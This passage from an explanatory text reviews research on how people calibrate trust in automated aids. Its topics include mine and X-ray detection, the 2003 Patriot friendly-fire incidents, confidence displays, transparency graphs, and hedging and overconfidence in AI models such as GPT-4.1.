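| Mines missed | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Share of marks that are true | 87% | 79% |
| Share of unmarked images without a mine | 80% | 88% |

An operator should be more sceptical of a mark at the second setting and more willing to trust the absence of one. Every participant used both settings, but the researchers told only half of them which one was in use and what false-alarm rate to expect. Nobody received feedback during the test, so the other half had to work this out from the images.

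The participants who did not know the setting answered "mine" more readily when the system gave more false alarms, as their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01. Among participants who knew the setting, the criterion hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. The informed group trusted the system more on average, but neither group trusted it less at the setting with more false alarms.

Being informed did not make people better at finding mines. Accuracy was 81% with few false alarms, 82% with many, and 84% in a later block without the system. With practice, the participants had become about as good as the system, and its help added nothing measurable. The information made their criterion steadier and their attitude more favourable, but Knocton and colleagues found no effect on sensitivity, so it is doubtful that the greater trust was a benefit.

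### When the stated figure is wrong

The informed participants heard that the system would give a false alarm on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but those were the rates for images without a mine. The rates across all images were 12% and 6%, so anyone who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were. Trust was nevertheless higher in this group. Perhaps people value openness about errors for its own sake, or perhaps they paid little attention to the exact number. Either way, an organisation that publishes an error rate has to state what it is a share of.

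A stated reliability figure can also go out of date. In one experiment that Strickland and colleagues analysed, the students were told that the aid's past performance indicated 90% reliability. This was true for the first 40 cases. Reliability then fell without warning to 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on the group, for the next 40 cases before returning to 90%.

The students doubted the 90% figure they were given. Their fitted starting estimates averaged between 77% and 84% in the three groups, compared with between 58% and 78% in the experiments that gave participants no figure. Participants in the face-matching experiment had also doubted the figure they were given. When reliability fell to 50% or 30%, most students adjusted their estimates. When it fell to 70%, the model without learning best described 47% of the students with a clear result.

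That fall tripled the error rate, from 4 errors in 40 cases to 12. An aid that was still right 90% of the time would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of making 12 or more errors in 40 cases, so counting the errors would have revealed the change. The experiment shows that many people won't correct an outdated figure themselves, even with immediate feedback. Because every group received the same stated figure, it can't show whether that figure made students slower to notice the change.

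### Learning how the aid judges

An operator who understands how an aid works can learn when to distrust it without first seeing it make errors. For instance, the formula for the probability of conflict fails if an aircraft makes a large turn near the crossing point. A controller who knows this can distrust the formula in exactly those cases.

*Human-Automated Judge Learning* (Bass and Pritchett, 2008) measures this kind of understanding by treating the aid as a second judge of the same situation. In the first of three phases, people judge cases alone, which shows how accurate they are. In the second, they judge each case, see the aid's judgment and judge again. In the third, they predict what the aid will answer.

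Suppose a controller puts the risk of a conflict at 40%, the aid puts it at 80%, and the controller then settles on 70%. The initial conflict between the two judgments is 40 percentage points, and the controller has compromised by moving three quarters of the way to the aid's estimate. If the controller's first answers come closer to the aid's over many cases, the controller has adapted to it. Several of the method's other measures, such as achievement and knowledge, come from the lens model. They help to show whether somebody who moves towards the aid is becoming more accurate or only agreeing with it more often.

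Bass and Pritchett tried the method on a simplified task of predicting air traffic conflicts. Displaying information about the aid's strategy to some participants affected both how much their judgments conflicted with the aid's and how far they compromised. Participants learned from the aid over time, and those who were more accurate without the aid were better at predicting the aid's judgments.

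That last result need not mean that better judges understood the aid better. Two accurate judges will tend to agree because both follow the truth. If the aid's judgments correlate 0.9 with the true state, and a person's errors are unrelated to the aid's, a person with an achievement of 0.7 can predict the aid with a correlation of 0.63 by repeating their own judgments. For a person with an achievement of 0.4, the correlation is 0.36. The method can detect this shortcut because it compares how similar people assume the aid is to them with how similar it actually is. In an earlier conference paper, *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, Bass and Pritchett reported that participants overestimated how close their judgments were to the aid's. People who make this mistake will be surprised when the aid disagrees with them, which is when a second opinion matters most.

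### Carrying an opinion from one task to another

People now use the same AI system for many unrelated tasks, and its reliability may differ greatly between them. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use a simulated AI assistant for three tasks in varying order. The assistant was right on 30% of the sentences it checked for grammatical errors, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each of ten items in a task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

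People's estimates of accuracy carried over from one task to the next. When someone's final estimate in one task was 10 percentage points higher, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Someone who finished the picture questions with an estimate of 90% would therefore start the next task with an estimate about 18 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task at 30%.

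In this experiment, that optimism was mistaken. Accuracy averaged 45% on the two tasks other than picture questions and 75% on the two other than grammar, so good experience with one task was a sign of worse performance on the others. But the participants had no way of knowing this, and the researchers' standard, under which a rational person ignores earlier tasks when judging a new one, is too strict. A system that does one job badly may well be poorly made, so it is reasonable to give that experience some weight until there is direct evidence about the new task.

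Participants then gave that evidence too little weight. By Bayes' rule, if an estimate of 70% carries the weight of ten past cases, one wrong answer should lower it by 70/11, or about 6 points. Biswas and colleagues worked out how much weight each person gave to the starting estimate by asking beforehand how a right or wrong answer would change it. Participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as the rule required, and so by less than their own answers had implied.

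Participants acted on these mistaken estimates, letting the assistant answer more often when they believed it was accurate and less often when they were confident in themselves. The assistant's actual accuracy on one task affected their first estimate in the next only through the belief they had formed about it. Someone impressed by an assistant's answers about pictures may therefore give it grammar to check, and ten corrections may not be enough to change that impression.

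### The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar tracks. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March, the software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The display showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the Tornado's reply system had a fault the airmen didn't know about.

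The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that radar interference had produced a false ballistic-missile track. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to be ready but did not intend to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one of them launched. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the aircraft. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit, so even a fatal error may not have given them immediate feedback.

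The error rate depends on whether the errors are divided by engagements or by friendly flights. American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine of them against real ballistic missiles, so two of the 11, or 18%, were errors. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 2% to 52%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counts some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, which makes the rate about one error in 20,000 flights. This is the same base-rate effect as with the marked bags, since friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

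No crew could have discovered an error rate of one in 20,000 flights by watching outcomes, because ruling out that rate would take about 60,000 flights without an error.

The crew that fired on the Tornado also had little other information to check. Their battery was still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States and could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for a second type of identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The British inquiry puts the time for the decision at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds.

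Others did have evidence they could have passed on. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but that operator training never included this information. According to the Defense Science Board, the electronic identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises. There were also anecdotal reports of close calls from the 1991 Gulf War. Yet the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

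The crews could also have learned why the software might be wrong. Its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. It also found that the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

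A crew that knew about the test results and the broad criteria would have had a specific reason to doubt a lone "missile" descending towards a friendly airfield. The decision would still have been hard, since waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

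The Army later added similar incidents to its training and began teaching operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* that such errors still occurred in tests of later software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

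## Showing uncertainty to the operator

The Navy psychologist Susan Kirschenbaum has pointed out that automation can hide uncertainty from operators or even create it. A display that shows only "conflict" or "no conflict" hides how likely a conflict is. On the Vincennes, if Cox's account is right, the computer created uncertainty by reassigning the airliner's track number.

A designer who wants operators to see how uncertain an estimate is can add four kinds of information to it:

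| Addition | Example for the 62% pair |
|---|---|
| The aid's confidence in this case | "Conflict, 62%" |
| Variability of the underlying data | Wind error makes each aircraft's position uncertain by 3 miles along its path |
| The aid's reasoning | The aid assumed that both aircraft would hold their headings |
| Raw evidence | The positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft |

Any of these may help the operator tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones, or may only make the operator accept more or fewer of its answers regardless of whether they are right. In signal detection terms, the first effect raises sensitivity and the second moves the criterion. Moving the criterion doesn't help the operator identify the aid's mistakes, but it can still reduce errors if the operator was relying on the aid too much or too little.

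### Variability in the data

In *The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance* (Bass, Baumgart and Shepley, 2013), 32 participants did a simplified version of the controller's task. They judged the probability that two aircraft would come into horizontal conflict. The participants and the aid both worked from noisy sensor data. Some participants saw only the aid's probability, while others also saw information about the aid's strategy, the variability of the cues, or both.

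All the participants' judgments improved when they had the aid's information. Those who also saw the variability of the cues had significantly higher achievement with the aid than those who saw only its probability.

Suppose an aid predicts that each of two pairs of aircraft is on an exact collision course, and always assumes that the passing distance has a standard deviation of 3.16 miles. It gives both pairs an 89% probability of conflict. If the data for the first pair are steady and the true standard deviation is 2 miles, the correct probability is 99%. If the data for the second pair are noisy and the true standard deviation is 5 miles, it is 68%. A controller who reads the same noisy data will tend to share the aid's errors, so agreement between them is little reassurance. A display of the variability would show the controller that the estimate for the first pair should be higher and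 the estimate for the second lower.

This works only if the aid's figure excludes the variability. Paielli and Erzberger's formula already includes the wind error, so a controller who lowered its 62% estimate because the wind was uncertain would count that error twice.

The experiment was small. Achievement is a correlation over all cases, so a higher value means better judgments but doesn't show whether participants relied on the aid less when it was wrong. They may only have become more consistent. *A conceptual framework to guide the design and evaluation of human interaction* (Baumgart, 2012), a doctoral dissertation, examined a conflict-prediction task and a task about the quality of care for high blood pressure. In both, displays that helped people understand the cues led to higher achievement than displays that only helped them perceive the cues. Most of the difference came from consistency,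 not knowledge of the task.

Information about an aid's data is most useful when it shows exactly when the aid will fail. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a task in which an aid points to the wrong location whenever its data are more than 24 hours old or come from only one sensor. The display can show the age of the data and the number of sensors, so a user who has learned the rule can follow the aid in the 70% of cases where it is right and ignore it in the rest. Few real systems have errors this easy to predict.

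### Different formats for the same confidence

In Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments with coloured dots, strength ratings such as "Orange 2.14" brought no measurable gain. Perhaps people did not know how to interpret such a number. Bartlett and McCarley therefore tested other formats in three further experiments, reported in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the raw value with a likelihood ratio and a confidence rating, then tested confidence expressed in words, with and without a visual scale.

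The numerical formats can express the same evidence. When an aid has a d′ of 3 and the colours are equally common, a raw value of 1.22 is equivalent to a ratio of 39 to 1 and a confidence of 97.5%. Participants performed about equally well with every format, and no better than predicted by some of the least efficient strategies for combining two judgments.

Misunderstanding the number was therefore probably not the main obstacle. Someone who understands "97.5%" still has to weigh it against their own impression of the dots, which has no number attached.

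The possible gain from showing uncertainty is also smaller than one might expect. In the X-ray example, an operator who made perfect use of the strength of the aid's evidence would make only 15 fewer errors in 1,000 bags than one who made perfect use of its yes-or-no answers.

### "Somewhat" or "highly" confident

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested a simple display of confidence. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles. They had to consider travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and adjust these for conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant it was right 90% and 60% of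 the time, and both figures were exact.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time taken for correct decisions | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The students sensibly relied on the aid less when its confidence was lower. But they were no better at telling right advice from wrong than the students who saw no labels, with an overall d′ of 1.98 compared with 1.99. Their d′ was 1.87 at the lower level of confidence and 1.80 at the higher.

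The labels may still have been useful. Suppose someone can tell the aid's right advice from its wrong advice with a d′ of 2. They would choose correctly 87.3% of the time with the best single criterion and 88.8% of the time with the best criterion for each label. Perfect use of the labels would thus prevent about 15 errors in 1,000 missions, and with only about 65 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

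Other experiments have found some benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues describe one by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots who had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence in each case were less prone to over-reliance than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. With two options and no other information, always rejecting this advice makes sense only if it is wrong more than half the time. In the vehicle task, doing so would have been a mistake, because 60% of the low-confidence advice was right.

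Alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", have also worked better than two-level alarms in studies that Tatasciore and colleagues cite. The middle level probably helps people estimate how likely a real problem is.

### A similarity score or a yes-or-no answer

Face recognition systems calculate a similarity score and compare it with a threshold, so a designer can show an officer either the score or only the answer. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared these two displays using output from a real system. Londoners judged 160 pairs of photographs, only 16 of which showed two different people. They judged each pair first without help and then with the system's output. In one experiment, 54 people saw a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. In another, 56 people saw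 only "match" or "mismatch".

The system was right about every pair, and participants knew it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Both kinds of output improved their sensitivity by almost the same amount, but nobody reached the 100% accuracy they would have had by always following the system.

The yes-or-no answer made people more inclined to say "match", so they missed more of the pairs that showed different people. This bias appeared even in their first judgment of each pair, before they saw the system's answer. With nine matches to every mismatch, leaning towards "match" can reduce total errors. But at a border, accepting an impostor is usually the worse mistake, so the score may be the better choice even though it did not improve sensitivity.

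The score also affected confidence. People who saw it changed their confidence most when it was far from the threshold, while those who saw only the answer changed their confidence about equally for all pairs. Mueller and colleagues call the second group overconfident on the pairs where the system was least certain. But the system made no errors, so greater confidence in its answers was never misplaced, and the experiments can't show whether a score helps people catch a system's mistakes.

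### Showing the aid's reasoning

Researchers call a display of an aid's reasoning "transparency". In the vehicle experiment, every student worked with both low and high transparency. At the high level, bar graphs showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had included. If the aid had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph.

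| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time taken for correct decisions | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Unlike the confidence labels, the graphs helped students tell right advice from wrong. They also made students more willing to agree, and for wrong advice the two effects cancelled out. Students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, although the cause of each one was visible on the screen.

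Based on the rates in the table, students' overall accuracy in choosing the right vehicle rose modestly, from about 82.5% at low transparency to 86.5% at high transparency. In practice missions without the aid, they had been right 82 to 84% of the time. The aid was less accurate than the students, and it seems to have helped only when they could see how it had reached its answer.

Graphs like these might help even without a recommendation, since people could use them to make their own choice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the graphs from that of the recommendation in a similar task with 142 students. One group saw no graphs, another saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the aid had calculated them. Every student did 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time,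 and 60 without.

Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89%. With both graphs and recommendations, students were right 91% of the time, which was better than both the aid's accuracy and their own without recommendations. People matching faces with a 95%-accurate system seldom achieved this, but that system was much more accurate than they were and did not show how it had gone wrong.

The graphs did not improve accuracy when shown without recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information helped only when it came with a recommendation. This conclusion is tentative, because a direct test found no reliable difference between the information's effects with and without a recommendation.

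After every mission, students who saw graphs also had to say whether the information in them was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. This small difference fits the idea that a recommendation makes people examine the evidence less closely. But the question and the feedback on it may have made students check the graphs more carefully than they otherwise would have.

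Explanations in words can be less useful. In Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, 126 participants steered a ship and tried to identify which of six other ships was following or approaching it. The ships moved at random about a quarter of the time, and in earlier studies people without an aid were right in only about half the trials. An aid that highlighted the most likely suspect made people faster and more accurate. Half of them also received a written explanation of why the aid had highlighted that ship, but it had little effect on any aspect of their performance. Patton and colleagues note that reading an explanation can compete for attention with the task.

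### The workload that a display adds

Extra information on a screen takes time to read, but it may also save the operator some work. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, students took 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision without graphs, 19.9 seconds with graphs of the final scores, and 15.7 seconds with graphs that also showed the calculation. The most detailed graphs were presumably quicker to use than the simpler ones because students didn't have to work out where a score came from. Students also rated their workload lower with the most detailed graphs.

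A tool that mainly adds more to read can do harm. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, tested a table that recorded every change in the aircraft around a ship, such as a new heading or speed. In earlier research by others, the table had worked better than four other tools, but participants had only had to notice changes.

This time, 51 students defended a simulated frigate. They had to classify aircraft by threat, judge how soon the hostile ones would arrive and shoot them down. They also had to notice when an aircraft that had seemed harmless or uncertain became hostile. The 25 students with the table missed 14.9% of these changes, compared with 13.2% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students with the table also rated their mental load higher, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 6.3, and significantly more hostile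 aircraft hit their ship.

The students looked at the table only 2.4% of the time. Yet students with the table failed more often than those without it to react to a critical change they had looked at, on the radar or in the table. Vallières and colleagues suggest that the extra information left them too little attention to take in what they saw. Only 8 of the 33 changes in each four-minute scenario were critical, so the table also contained much that did not matter.

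In a second experiment, 39 other students only had to report critical changes, and the table helped them. They used it for 46% of their selections of aircraft, compared with 12.5% in the first experiment. A tool that burdens someone with four tasks can therefore help someone who has only one. Marusich (2016) likewise warns that command and control displays will harm awareness, trust and decisions if they exceed the limits of human processing.

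A confidence label is a much smaller addition. In the vehicle experiment, the labels had no overall effect on workload or decision time. However, students worked more slowly and reported more effort when the label showed only "somewhat" confident.

### AI systems that hedge in words

AI systems that communicate in ordinary language can also express doubt in words. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied such hedges in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle game. A person who could see the finished pattern, but not the pieces or the board, told an AI model, GPT-4.1, which pieces to place. The model sometimes chose the wrong piece, for instance when a description fitted more than one.

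In the main experiment, 210 people in Britain read the recorded exchanges from that person's point of view. They rated how likely each move was to be right and chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
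|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| A precise description of the chosen piece added | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description, plus hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A plain description of the piece helped considerably, because they could compare it with the pattern in front of them. Hedges on wrong moves helped further, and made people about as good at telling right moves from wrong ones as those who could see the board.

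The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty used the same wording but made decisions worse than the description alone did. They led people to turn down 7 more of every 100 wrong moves, but also 19 more of every 100 right ones. Poelitz and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory.

The difference lay in where the hedges appeared. The researchers had placed the helpful ones themselves, only on moves they knew were wrong, which no working system can do. The other hedges appeared whenever the model, asked separately, spread its belief widely over the available pieces. In the exchanges used for the experiment, the confidence the model gave for its chosen piece was no higher for right moves than for wrong ones, so people could learn very little from hedges based on those beliefs.

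An earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which Poelitz and colleagues cite, compared confident answers with answers that began with phrases like "I'm not sure". The hedges made people less likely to accept the answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. This is what one would expect if hedges make people more sceptical in general.

The models in the puzzle game also seldom signalled uncertainty unprompted. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the instructions with images of the board, GPT-4.1 produced requests for clarification in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%. GPT-5's requests were about twice as common in turns where the original move had been wrong, so they gave some information about where mistakes were likely. The other two models produced too few requests for the researchers to tell whether theirs did the same.

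### When stated confidence is badly calibrated

The confidence an aid displays may be consistently too high or too low. Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time and follows the aid whenever it displays more than 80% confidence. If the aid displays 90% but is right only 70% of the time, following it lowers the operator's accuracy by 10 percentage points. If it displays 70% but is right 90% of the time, the operator ignores it and misses a 10-point gain. Anyone who has checked the aid's record can correct for such errors, for example by reading "90%" as 70%.

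Correction is impossible if the aid is no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. GPT-4.1 came close to this in the puzzle game. It gave its chosen pieces an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of its choices were right. Poelitz and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to average 53%, which removed the overconfidence but made the probabilities no better at identifying errors. In a random pair of one right and one wrong choice, the right one had the higher probability 64% of the time before rescaling and 62% afterwards, compared with 50% by chance.

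When the researchers asked the model directly how strongly it believed in each piece, its average confidence was 55% and the separation was about the same, at 65%. When they added pieces that looked like the right one, all three models became much less accurate, but their stated uncertainty hardly rose. Their belief often moved to a single look-alike instead of spreading over several.

Explanations don't necessarily make up for uninformative confidence. In Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, 57 people with some experience of AI checked 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The detection system was right about 14 of them, and the researchers chose the alerts so that its confidence didn't indicate whether it was right. One group saw only the system's verdicts. Another could also explore explanations on a dashboard,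 and a third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the system was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but somebody who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70%, so most of the gain could have come from people agreeing more often without getting better at spotting wrong verdicts. When the system disagreed with their right answers, chatbot users gave up nearly nine in ten of them. With only 19 people in each group, the small difference in accuracy between the dashboard and the chatbot means little, but the fall in self-reliance was large.

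Well-calibrated confidence can also become badly calibrated when the base rate changes, as it does between the X-ray test and the checkpoint.

### When displayed uncertainty helps

Displayed uncertainty seems to help under the following conditions, though the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The display differs between right and wrong outputs | Identical hedges helped only when they marked real errors (Poelitz and colleagues) | Fairly strong: random assignment and the same wording, but recordings of a single model |
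| It adds something that the estimate leaves out | People who also saw the variability of the cues judged better (Bass and colleagues) | Weak: one small experiment, and the reason for the gain is an inference |
| The operator can check the output against other evidence | Descriptions of pieces and graphs of the aid's reasoning improved decisions (Poelitz and colleagues, Tatasciore and colleagues) | Moderate: found in different tasks, but the vehicle graphs did not help people reject wrong advice |
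| The operator has attention to spare | A table of changes helped with one task but not with four (Vallières and colleagues) | Moderate: the table showed changes, not uncertainty, and the comparison is between two experiments |
| The operator adjusts reliance by the right amount | Performance stayed well below the best possible level in every confidence format (Bartlett and McCarley) | Strong evidence that people often fail to do this, but little on how to change it |

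The cumulative-risk display for pilots met the first two conditions, because it distinguished safe routes from dangerous ones and the students could tell little from the radar images alone.

Operators have difficulty checking an aid when the same cases are hard for both. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which confidence scores made people more selective about the advice they accepted but did not improve their decisions. The participants also struggled with the cases in which the system had low confidence, so knowing when to doubt it did not give them a better answer.

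In such cases, the operator may do better to seek new evidence than to study the same display longer. A screener can open the bag. A controller who knows that the 62% probability of conflict is mostly due to wind error can wait for a later prediction. If the predicted separation is still 4 miles when the aircraft are 4 minutes from reaching it, the probability of conflict will have risen to 76%, but any turn will then have to be sharper.
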